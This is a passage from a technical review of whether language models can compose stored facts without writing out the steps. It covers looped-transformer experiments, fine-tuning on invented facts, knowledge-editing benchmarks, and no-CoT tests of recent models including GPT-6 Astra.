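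The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent, averaged over four to six runs.

| Model | Answer only, peak | Answer only, end of training | Every token, peak | Every token, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Baton-Q | 85 | 29 | 69 | 12 |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99 | 99 | 78 | 49 |

With answer-only training, two of the three solve the task and keep the solution. With every-token training, none does.

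### Three conditions for composing unfamiliar facts

Zhang and Chen propose that a model can answer out-of-distribution (OOD) questions if it meets three conditions. They tested each condition by changing one feature of one model.

Both hops must run the computation that answers atomic questions. An ordinary transformer breaks this condition because its two hops use different layers, which is the storage explanation. Baton-H breaks it under every-token training because it has to predict the second relation at the point where it works out the bridge. Zhang and Chen found that removing that one training target rescued Baton-H's ID accuracy and also raised its peak OOD accuracy from 0 to 93%, but OOD accuracy fell to 6% by the end of training.

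The bridge must also reach the second hop as its embedding, which the plain loop does not ensure. To test this, Zhang and Chen changed Baton-Q₀ so that the slot held the hidden state, rescaled to the usual size, instead of the embedding. Under answer-only training, final OOD accuracy fell from 99% to 2%. ID accuracy was still 92%, and the state still predicted the correct bridge for at least 99.9% of the OOD questions. This test reverses Fu and colleagues' intervention, and its result agrees with theirs. It was the only test whose outcome Zhang and Chen predicted from the conditions before running it.

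The remaining condition is that, in the second loop, the word before the answer must not have access to an answer computed in the first. Baton-Q violates this condition in atomic sentences. For "Bea 's birthplace is", it can compute "Lima" in the first loop and store it in a slot that the final word can read in the second. The model then learns to copy the answer instead of looking it up again. By the end of answer-only training, at least 98% of its atomic answers about graph B changed when Zhang and Chen wrote another entity into that slot. The lookup had also weakened for people in graph B, who appeared only in atomic sentences. OOD questions need that lookup for their second hop. Hiding the slot raised accuracy at the end of training from 29% to 80% on average, although one run in four still ended at 44%.

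The conditions fit the failures partly because Zhang and Chen derived them from those failures, so the single-change tests are better evidence. Those tests all used small networks and one sentence format. The conditions also leave some failures unexplained. With rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order, Baton-Q₀ fell from a peak of 99% to 82% even with answer-only training.

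### Why DiscoLoop worked in one study and failed in another

DiscoLoop adds predicted embeddings back at every token, including the last one before the answer. Zhang and Chen found that this lets the network avoid composing. In the first loop, it can memorise that "Ana, mother, birthplace" leads to Lima. DiscoLoop then adds Lima's embedding at the last token, and the second loop copies it. In all 32 of their DiscoLoop runs, the network learned to answer at least 99% of the training composites in the first loop and never stopped doing so.

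Changing what DiscoLoop added between the loops showed that the networks were copying. When the embedding at the answer position was replaced with a wrong entity's, the network gave that entity as its answer for 99% of training composites and for every test question. Replacing the bridge with another person changed the answer to match in at most 1% of cases. The networks had stored the composites even though the architecture was designed to prevent this.

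Zhang and Chen then stopped DiscoLoop from adding anything at the answer position but kept the correction everywhere else. Two runs using Fu and colleagues' format of bare symbols both reached 100% on the ID test, and scored 97% and 100% on the OOD test. Replacing the bridge now changed the answer to match the new bridge in 94% and 99% of OOD questions. Supplying the bridge as an embedding therefore works as Fu and colleagues say, and the disagreement is only about the copying route.

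In Fu and colleagues' own runs, the networks also began by memorising composites in the first loop, but stopped doing so after about 500 passes through the data, just as test accuracy jumped. Their paper does not give the network size or all the training settings for this task. Zhang and Chen tried other learning rates, stronger weight decay, weaker corrections and the adjustable version of the correction, but could not find the setting that makes the difference. Their plain loop's ID result was 78%, close to the published 71%, so a general fault in the reproduction seems unlikely.

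### How many composites a plain loop needs

The plain loop also gives conflicting results under answer-only training. It learned to answer OOD questions in Kohli and colleagues' experiment but mostly failed in the two-graph experiments.

| Looped design | φ | What training kept out of composites | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, with two halves sharing parameters | 12.6 | 5% of the facts | Rises slowly |
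| Four layers, run two to eight times | 7.2 | 5% of the facts | Rises after long training |
| Plain loop, facts as symbols | 2 | Everyone in graph B | 8.3% |
| Plain loop, facts as sentences | 2 | Everyone in graph B | At most 1.2% |
| Plain loop, facts as sentences | 4 | Everyone in graph B | At most 7.2% |

Zhang and Chen used the last experiment to test whether the baselines simply had too few composites. Doubling the number of composites raised the plain loop's ID accuracy from about 20% to 100% but barely changed its OOD accuracy. They note that their ratio was still lower than those in the successful experiments.

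The experiments also differ in what they withhold. When training keeps a random 5% of facts out of composites, nearly everyone is still a bridge through other facts, so the network practises using its hidden state for Bea as the input to a second lookup, even if no training composite has her birthplace as its second fact. With two separate graphs, it gets no such practice for anyone in graph B. None of these studies ran a plain loop on separate graphs with a ratio of 7 or more, so they cannot show whether the number of composites or the missing practice matters more.

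### Training on every token

The Baton models show that a network can learn to compose unfamiliar facts and then lose the ability, although its training facts stay the same. Zhang and Chen looked for the cause in the loss, which they could calculate exactly because they had generated all the data. At most points in a sentence, the earlier words determine the next one. After "Ana 's mother 's", however, any of Bea's ten relations could follow. They divide the every-token loss into three parts:

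L = H + R + Δ

H is the uncertainty that remains even if the model reproduces exactly how often each word followed each phrase in training. R is how much lower the loss is for a model that reproduces those frequencies than for one that treats all entities alike. Δ is the only part that depends on the model's parameters. It is zero for a model that treats all entities alike and −R for one that reproduces the frequencies exactly.

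Suppose the training set contains two sentences beginning "Ana 's mother 's", one continuing with "birthplace" and the other with "boss". A model that treats all entities alike gives each of the ten relations a probability of 1/10. A model that has memorised these two sentences gives each of their continuations a probability of 1/2, which reduces its loss by ln 5, or about 1.61, per sentence. Across the training set, R averages 2.03 per two-hop sentence, of which 1.37 comes from the position of the second relation. Every-token training therefore rewards a network for remembering which questions were in the training set, while answer-only training does not do so at that position.

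Removing this reward did not restore the accuracy, so the reward does not seem to explain the decline by itself. For Baton-Q₀, Zhang and Chen first replaced each observed next word with the full set of training frequencies, which removes the random variation between examples. OOD accuracy at the end of training rose from 49% to 73%. They then used the frequencies of a predictor that treats everyone alike, which removed the reward for memorising. Accuracy ended at 58%, far below the 99% reached with answer-only training.

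Predicting the second relation seems to contribute to low OOD accuracy. With the even-handed frequencies, dropping the training target after "Ana 's mother 's" kept OOD accuracy at 99%, while adding only that target to answer-only training lowered it to 37%. But with ordinary training text, dropping the same target gave only 61%, so other words in the sentence also contribute.

The decline happened in the second hop. In 17 of 18 runs, the model still identified the correct bridge for at least 86% of OOD questions at the end of training, and in every run it still recalled all the atomic facts about graph B. Giving the second loop the true bridge's embedding raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. The networks therefore lost many of the answers even though they had both facts in one shared store and usually had the right bridge in the right form. Zhang and Chen do not know why. Changing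 the weight decay, the learning rate or another optimiser setting late in training did not remove the decline.

These results make it harder to generalise from the other looped experiments to language models, because Wang and colleagues, Kohli and colleagues and Fu and colleagues all used answer-only training in their composition tests. Fu and colleagues also trained three looped models of 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of web and mathematical text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven standard benchmarks, against 49.3% for the plain loop. The benchmarks cover general knowledge and language rather than chains of stored facts, so this small gain does not show whether DiscoLoop composes facts it learned from ordinary text.

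## Adding and editing facts in pretrained language models

Pretrained language models are trained on far more varied data than the small networks trained on invented graphs, and some of that data may have given them practice at composing facts. It may also have contained the answers. A model that can name the birthplace of a famous singer's mother, for example, may have memorised it from a text that states it. Experimenters avoid this problem by fine-tuning a pretrained model on facts about invented people and then testing it on compositions of those facts, which cannot have appeared in its training data.

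### Invented couples

Balesni and colleagues wrote 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. The training set included both atomic facts of every chain as question-answer pairs. For 450 chains, it also included the two-hop question, answered once directly and once step by step, to encourage the models to learn the general procedure. They tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 chains. With 30 wordings of each question, the training set had 68,580 question-answer pairs.

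Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this data. All four recalled the atomic facts and did well on the test questions when they wrote out the steps, but scored at chance level when they had to answer directly. For Llama and Qwen, they could also measure the probability the models assigned to the right city. Throughout training, it was about the same as for a city taken from another test question, so the models showed no sign of progress towards the right answer.

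They also tried training without the step-by-step examples, and without any two-hop questions. Direct answers stayed at chance either way, and the step-by-step answers got worse.

This is an out-of-distribution test, because nobody in the 243 test chains appears in any training composite. Zhang and colleagues, among others, found that ordinary transformers trained from scratch fail such tests too. The ratio of composites to atomic facts, φ, was also low, at about 0.3 (450 to 1,386), compared with 7.2 in Wang and colleagues' main run. Each spouse was the bridge in only one composite, so chaining saved no storage. Balesni and colleagues accept that this may have put too little pressure on the models to chain facts, but note that the ratio in ordinary pretraining text may be no higher.

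### Two interventions that failed

Balesni and colleagues first tested whether the facts were stored in the wrong layers. If each fact were stored in one random layer, the two facts of a chain would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50%. Layer order therefore seemed unlikely to be the whole problem, but they tried to control it anyway. They trained only the first 12 or so of Llama's 32 layers on the marriages, then only the next 12 on the birthplaces, and finally all the layers on two-hop questions. They ran these stages twice to limit forgetting. The loss on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

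Their other intervention trained Llama to identify the spouse internally. They added a loss at layer 10, on the last word of the phrase describing the spouse. One version rewarded a hidden state from which the output layer would predict the spouse's name, and another rewarded a hidden state similar to the name's embedding. Llama learned to produce these states for the training couples but not for the test couples, so the experiment could not show whether identifying the spouse correctly would have been enough. The added loss also did not train Llama to use the spouse's identity in a second lookup.

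### Two settings that worked

The models did better when the two facts appeared together. In one experiment, Balesni and colleagues kept the invented couples but put each marriage and the matching birthplace in the same training document. In another, they put the facts in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, mixed with facts about ten other couples. Llama answered some of the two-hop questions directly in both cases.

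The same-document result is weak evidence of chaining. Balesni and colleagues point out that when "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" share a document, the model can learn to associate Russ with Showing directly. Putting facts about three other couples between the two sentences lowered accuracy, though not to chance. But a model that linked Russ with every city in his document would also beat chance. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss remained slightly lower than for random answers.

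The stronger evidence comes from chains with one invented fact and one real one. For example, Llama is trained on the fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created Nadia's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues built 17 sets of about 20 such facts, each covering a different kind of real entity, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama on each set. The copies recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly. No shortcut could explain this, because nothing in the model's earlier training connects Nadia with Scala's creator.

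Balesni and colleagues could not explain why a real second fact helped so much, and differences in the training settings did not account for it. They suspected a mismatch in the bridge's form, like the one found in looped transformers, but this does not explain why the mismatch would be less severe when the bridge is a real entity.

They warn from the contrast between their experiments that both success and failure can be spurious. A model that answers questions about real people may have memorised the answers or seen the facts side by side. A model may fail on invented facts because fine-tuning on a few hundred artificial couples is unlike the way a large model normally learns. The first version of their paper, in 2024, called the failure the "two-hop curse". The revised version concludes that language models can chain facts latently, but unreliably.

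### What earlier training must contain

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, used the mixed design before Balesni and colleagues broadened it. They paired 20 invented people with 20 real cities. In one version the new fact came first in the chain, as in "John Doe lives in Tokyo", and the test question was which language people speak in John Doe's city. In the other the new fact came second, as in "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", and the test question was who is mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple.

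They scored OLMo-7b, an open model, by where it ranked the right answer among the 20 possible answers, with 0 as the top rank and 9.5 as the average for guessing. They also repeated the fine-tuning with some of the model's 32 layers held fixed.

| Layers held fixed | Rank when the new fact comes first | Rank when the new fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
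| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model could state the new facts perfectly with either group of layers fixed, but it could use them in only one of the two hops. It needed to store a fact in the earlier layers to use it as a first hop and in the last layers to use it as a second hop. This is the same two-copy algorithm, in a model with 7 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the layers, so it can create both copies.

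Feng and colleagues then asked how a model learns to use new facts. When a model reads a consequence of a fact, it can learn to deduce that consequence only if it already knows the fact, so they predicted that models would need to learn facts before their consequences.

To test this, Feng and colleagues gave each city a random animal and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe dax Tokyo, and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe wug the tiger. No training sentence stated which animal belonged to which city. One copy of the model learned the dax facts for 80 people and then the wug consequences. Another learned the consequences first, and a third learned everything mixed together. All three learned the training sentences. The researchers then taught each copy dax facts about 20 new people and tested it on the consequences. The copy that had learned consequences first did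 much worse than the other two. It still improved a little, which they attribute to a mechanism they have not identified.

A second experiment tested how far the model had stored the consequences rather than learned to derive them. Feng and colleagues recorded how the parameters of one copy of the model changed while it learned the consequences, then added those changes to another copy, which had learned different dax facts about the same people. The second copy should give the first copy's answers if the changes held only stored composites, and answers that follow from its own facts if they held a way of deriving consequences. The average rank of the derived answers improved from 9.13 to 1.13. The first copy's answers also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30, so the model had partly stored the composites as well. When the changes came from a model that had learned the consequences without the facts,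 the derived answers stayed at 8.38 and the stored ones reached 0.43, so that model had done almost nothing but memorise.

This result is better than the fine-tuning results for invented biographies, where learning compositions after atomic facts did not help with held-out people. The second hop probably explains the difference. Feng and colleagues' new people were connected to the same 20 cities as the first 80 people, so each city had already served as a bridge for about four of those 80.

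The test included only 20 new people, and the results depended heavily on the learning rate and training length. At one learning rate, the model learned the facts just as well but ranked their consequences much lower. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models of similar size showed the same effects more weakly. They also memorised more, since the added parameter changes carried over more of the first copy's answers.

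### Learning the first relation by rote

If a model must know a fact before it can learn to use it, learning the fact more thoroughly might help. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B and two relations of 100 invented facts each. The model first trained only on who is the mother of whom, for up to 20 passes through the data. It then trained for 15 passes on both those facts and where the children had studied. Finally, it was tested on where a given mother's child had studied.

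| Passes on the first relation alone | Correct when generating an answer | Correct when choosing among 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 14% | 13% |
| 15 | 14% | 16% |
| 20 | 36% | 16% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that deeper memorisation helps later inference, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. The score for generated answers rose in a single jump at 20 passes, and the multiple-choice score did not rise with it. With about 100 test chains, the jump represents about 22 more right answers. The model with more rote learning also had more training overall, so the benefit may come from the extra training rather than from memorising first. The generation score also counts any response of up to 50 tokens that contains the right answer, so a model could write out the middle step, whereas Balesni and colleagues rejected answers that named the bridge.

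### Why a stored composite keeps its old answer

Knowledge editing tests composition by changing an atomic fact and then querying the model for facts that follow from it. When an editor changes the birthplace of Bea, Ana's mother, from Lima to Cusco, the editing text mentions only Bea, so training adjusts the parameters that connect her with a birthplace. If the model has separately memorised that Ana's mother was born in Lima, that composite does not use those parameters and stays unchanged.

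A model that chains facts can also keep its old answer after an edit. It may have one copy of Bea's birthplace for each hop, and the edit may change only the copy used for direct questions. The old fact may also remain alongside the new one. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on false versions of real facts, it gave only the false answer for 29% of the facts it had known before, and both the old and the new answer for 37%.

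Two benchmarks from 2023 made such tests standard. MQuAKE, by Zhong and colleagues, tests models on questions of two to four hops after one or more facts in the chain have changed. RippleEdits, from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tests several kinds of consequences of an edit and checks that unrelated facts remain unchanged. It separately tests chains in which the edited fact comes first and chains in which it comes last.

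MQuAKE can overstate how well an editing method works when it combines these two cases in one score. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) found 1,852 cases in the 3,000-case version in which the new fact itself contained the final answer. Some evaluations also define success leniently. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would answer with something else.

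### Edits that work in only one position

Recent scores are easier to interpret when the two positions are separate. Fine-tuning changes many layers, while locate-then-edit methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate a change to particular layers, usually early ones that process the subject's name. The table combines Shi's results on MQuAKE, across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with results for 100 RippleEdits edits from *SUIT* (2025), which introduced the editing method of the same name.

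| Method and benchmark | Correct when the new fact comes first | Correct when the new fact comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, MQuAKE | 30% | 81–89% |
| AlphaEdit, MQuAKE | 46–53% | 2–12% |
| AlphaEdit, RippleEdits | 48% | 0% |
| SUIT, RippleEdits | 50% | 0% |
| MEMIT, RippleEdits | 26% | 0% |

The two families of methods fail in opposite positions. AlphaEdit writes Bea's new birthplace where the model processes the word "Bea". If the question says "Ana's mother" instead, the model identifies Bea only in later layers, which the edit did not change. This matches Feng and colleagues' layer experiment. It also explains why *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) inserts the same fact into several layers between the 5th and the 20th, so that a copy is available wherever the chain uses it.

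The pattern may also explain some results on larger models. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää et al., 2026) edited Qwen3-32B with realistic changes, such as a new company head, and made many of the new people fictional. When the edited models answered multi-hop questions directly, AlphaEdit scored 4% and ordinary fine-tuning 87%. The model has learned no other facts about an invented person, so many of these questions probably end with the new fact, the position that favours fine-tuning. On questions that needed two or three new facts, fine-tuning fell to 37%.

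### Practice questions or a better form

Gao and colleagues argue that updating knowledge is a reasoning problem. Their method gives the model a short background story about each change and has it write multi-hop questions that depend on the new fact. A copy of the model answers these questions with access to the story, and the edited model learns to imitate the answers without it. On the fictional updates, this raised the multi-hop score from 87% to 94%, and the score on questions combining several new facts from 37% to 72%. A control trained only on single-hop questions reached 89% and 63%, so most of the improvement on questions combining several new facts came from the training method, and a smaller part came from multi-hop practice.

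This kind of practice can also teach the model the composites themselves. Shi tested CaKE, an editing method that trains on reasoning questions written by another language model. CaKE outperformed plain fine-tuning only on questions whose answers already appeared in its training text. To exclude that effect, Shi selected 213 MQuAKE questions whose answer is an old fact about the new bridge. The table shows the percentage each method got right.

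| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chains with the original facts, no edit | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 |
| Gao and colleagues' type of self-written practice | 34 | 38 | 38 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 |

LEGIBLE is Shi's own method and uses no multi-hop questions. When an edit changes a person's citizenship to Japan, LEGIBLE adds a loss on the phrase "the country of citizenship of" that person. The loss pulls the hidden state at the end of the phrase towards the original model's state for "This is about Japan". It applies at the layer where the second hop finishes using the bridge. Another part of the loss keeps this hidden state unchanged for a few other people.

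Shi's measurements of the bridge agree with the earlier test in which inserting the right representation raised the scores. After plain fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden state at layer 24 was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before the edit. The models also often answered with the country itself when asked for its head of state. Across 18 variants of the editing methods on this model, accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with how often the bridge resembled the new entity.

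The choice of target for the loss mattered more than whether there was a loss. With everything else the same, pulling the hidden state towards the name's output embedding gave 22 to 23%, and towards its input embedding 25 to 27%. These targets are close to the two Balesni and colleagues had tried. On their benchmark of invented people and real entities, Llama-3-8B scored 17% after plain fine-tuning and at most 22% with their extra losses, but 49% with LEGIBLE. Naming the real entity in the question gave 67%, the most any method could be expected to reach. Input embeddings worked in DiscoLoop because its second lookup restarts from the first layer. In an ordinary transformer, the second lookup begins partway up, where the model represents an entity differently.

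The form of a fact can matter even when the model learns nothing new. Shi trained Qwen2.5-7B again on the first fact of two-fact chains when it already knew both facts. Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the chains from 75% to 57%, while LEGIBLE raised it to 89%. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates "active" facts, which help a model generalise, from "inert" ones that it can only recall. How easily a linear formula could read a fact from the model before fine-tuning was a better predictor of whether the fact would help the model generalise than whether the model could recall it. Its tests concern statistical guesses rather than strict chains, so they bear on composition only indirectly.

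The best way to correct the form is not settled. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) fine-tuned models on 1,000 facts at a time and pulled each entity's middle-layer state towards its state a few layers later, which beat plain fine-tuning in all 12 paired runs. In Shi's tests, the same method did worse than plain fine-tuning on all three models and damaged much of their other knowledge. Shi made one edit at a time, which may account for part of the difference.

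LEGIBLE also has drawbacks. After an edit, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the right answer for 66% of the facts it had known about other people under the same relation. That is better than the 42% after plain fine-tuning, but AlphaEdit preserved at least 93% of such facts. All of Shi's tests used a real entity as the bridge, and the loss takes its target from that entity. The method has no such target for Hay, the invented spouse, because the original model has never read about her.

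## What current language models answer without writing out the steps

Fine-tuning on invented facts may not resemble pretraining, so other researchers test models on real facts and tell them to answer immediately. Their main difficulty is showing that the model reached a right answer by chaining facts rather than recalling it from memory.

### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the usual measure, the compositionality gap, in 2022. It is the share of composite questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those whose atomic facts it gets right. For example, if a model answers both underlying atomic questions correctly for 80 of 100 two-hop questions, but gets 32 of those 80 composite questions wrong, the gap is 32/80, or 40%. The other 20 questions don't count, because the model lacks a fact it needs.

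Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, argue that the gap includes failures caused by unstable knowledge as well as failures of composition. A model may name Ana's mother correctly when the question is worded one way and incorrectly when it is worded another. If it then fails on the composite question, the unstable knowledge may be the cause. In the example, suppose the model's knowledge is unstable in 20 of the 80 cases, which include 15 of the 32 failures. Excluding those 20 cases leaves 17 failures in 60, a gap of 28%.

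A stricter procedure counts a composite question only if the model answers several rewordings of each atomic question correctly and consistently, and also answers each step on its own. In tests of models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on questions about historical dates, this rule removed 15 to 44% of the cases that the usual measure would have counted. It lowered the overall failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, but most of the failures remained. When a question combined six facts, every model with enough stable knowledge to test got at least 67% of the remaining questions wrong.

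Three models with almost equally stable knowledge failed 0%, 12% and 47% of questions that involve two facts. Yu and colleagues call this divergence composition collapse and attribute it to the models' post-training. The figures come from only 17 to 25 questions per model, each asking which of two events came first. A model can look up both dates in parallel, so the result is weak evidence about chains in which the second lookup depends on the first.

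### Removing the shortcuts

The gap also counts right answers that involve no chaining. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can answer "United States" without using her birth year, because her name often appears near those words. It can also ignore her name and guess a country that often hosts large events.

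To exclude such shortcuts, Yang and colleagues built a test called SOCRATES from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They chose facts that are each well known but that few texts combine. They removed questions in which some other relation leads from the first entity to the answer. This rule excludes their own example, because Johansson was born in the United States. They also removed universities whose names reveal the country. That left about 100,000 questions.

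They then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and deleted every question whose first entity and answer appeared in the same document, under any of their names. This left only 7,232 questions. During testing, they also dropped a question for a given model if the model wrote out the bridge, listed several candidates, or still answered correctly when the name was taken out of the question ("the year the person was born").

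The table gives the share of composite questions that the two best of the 41 tested models answered correctly when they had learned both atomic facts.

| Bridge entity | Questions in the test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall score is close to the score for years because 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge. The search for shared documents removed most of the others. The average depends heavily on which questions remain, so the two separate rows are more informative. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it scored 92.8% overall, and the type of bridge mattered much less.

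Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training text often presents facts about countries together or already combined. This would fit the evidence on second-hop practice from networks trained from scratch, but nobody has tested the explanation on these models.

Scores were about three times as high on a comparison set with the same mixture of relations but no filters. Yang and colleagues also checked an older set of celebrity questions by Press's group against one public collection of text. For 85% of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document.

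These scores are from 2024 models. At that time, larger models in a family did only slightly better than smaller ones, and Yang and colleagues concluded that adding parameters could do little to improve latent composition.

### Numbers as bridges

Newer models do better, even with the kind of bridge that GPT-4o failed on. A harder set of questions from January 2026 uses numbers as bridges. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Others use a number to identify the US state that joined the union in that position, or the Nobel laureate of the year 1900 plus that number. Three-hop versions also require the state's flower or the day of the month the laureate was born.

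Few texts connect Tesla's age with an element, so a model is unlikely to have stored the composite. Each type of question has many possible answers, and always giving the most common one would score under 5%. The set also avoids descriptions that work as names, such as "the 17th US president". A model may treat that phrase as another name for Andrew Johnson, which would turn two hops into one.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single lookups correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Missing knowledge is therefore not the main obstacle for a model of that generation. The table shows the percentage of questions that models answered correctly without writing out the steps.

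| Model and prompt | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, question only | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4, question and filler | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, question only | 46 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, question and filler | 60 | 34 |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

Filler tokens are text with no bearing on the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. The model processes each one through all its layers, so it does more computation before answering. A written chain of thought brings the bridge back to the early layers, but filler cannot do this in an ordinary transformer, so the gain probably comes from more room for lookups within the same number of layers. Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

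The Gemini scores are less certain than the others. Google offers no way to switch off that model's reasoning, so the test supplied the start of its reply and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. The scores would be too high if the service sometimes hid the model's reasoning. Scores also depend on how well known the facts are. On two-hop questions with filler, Opus 4 scored 52% on a selection of better-known facts, compared with 31% on the full set.

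Lookups are much harder to do in sequence. On related questions, Claude Opus 4.5 got 86% right when it had to add two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number and a composer's age at death, but only 7% when it also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum. A model can look up the two numbers in parallel, as in the comparison task of Wang and colleagues, but it needs the sum before it can look up the element.

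### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Subramani compared it with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions he wrote himself. He told both models to give the answer as their first word. He ran 22 of the prompts 20 times on each model and the other two 50 times, for a total of 540 answers per model. OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens for any of these answers.

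Four of the questions differ only in where the chain begins. Each describes a city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The step counts in the table include counting the letters.

| The question starts from | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein's city of birth | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
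| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, which one would expect if it works through the steps and runs out of capacity. Subramani estimates that Astra can answer questions of four or five hops that include at least one fairly rare fact, and that Sol's limit is two or three hops. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, and both scored zero on a decoding puzzle.

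The 540 answers give a good measure of how reliably each model handles these prompts, but there are only 24 prompts, all written by one person. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so Sol's 30% on the shortest chain may include some correct guesses. Astra is unlikely to have been guessing, since it got that question right every time. Subramani notes that his study is informal and that the hop counts in his charts may be off by one.

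*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a larger test, with 37 benchmarks answered without chain of thought (no-CoT). One has 1,000 lookup questions with chains of up to ten hops. Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 63% correctly. Such tasks often supply their facts in the prompt, which makes chaining easier, so the perfect score is compatible with Subramani's limit of four or five hops.

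The same work updates an earlier estimate of how much models can do without writing anything down. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured this for 14 models as the time a person needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5 the time was about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Their tasks test recall, mathematics, code and puzzles, so the measure is much broader than composition.

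Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which was too high for the method to work properly. A direct calculation gave an estimate of 2.5 hours, with almost no upper limit on the uncertainty. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on them, which reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. They think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. A reader objected that nothing in the data supports the assumed zeros, and that Astra might do quite well on tasks of two to four hours. The summary of the results cites a separate estimate of 30 minutes by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, based on mathematics alone.

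### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra's design

Much of the discussion of Astra's scores concerns a claim that it is a looped transformer. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, covers diverse datasets, the filtering of personal information and reinforcement learning, but does not describe the layers. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that models are becoming "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all", and connects this with better pretraining. The essay does not mention looping.

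The claim comes from a news outlet, The Information. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent*, the outlet reported that OpenAI's approach resembles that of Huginn, a research model that runs a block of layers up to 64 times, and that OpenAI limits the technique to keep written reasoning legible. Pachocki responded on the social network X, and *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* quotes his statement that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Fortune reports that he promised more details later (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026).

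The number of loops in Astra is unknown. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent* gives a guess of three or four, based on Pachocki's limit on depth, but it is unclear whether that limit applies to each token or to a whole answer. In some looped designs, the early loops on one token can read results from the late loops on previous tokens, so the hidden computation could grow with the length of the text. OpenAI has not disclosed whether Astra works this way.

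### Three explanations for the improvement

Subramani thinks looping may explain much of the difference. A looped model can retrieve facts from its early layers more than once. It also passes a whole hidden state from one loop to the next, which can hold far more information than the single token that each step of written reasoning adds. Small looped networks show that the mechanism is possible, but Zhang and Chen's results with every-token training give no firm reason to expect a jump of this size from looping.

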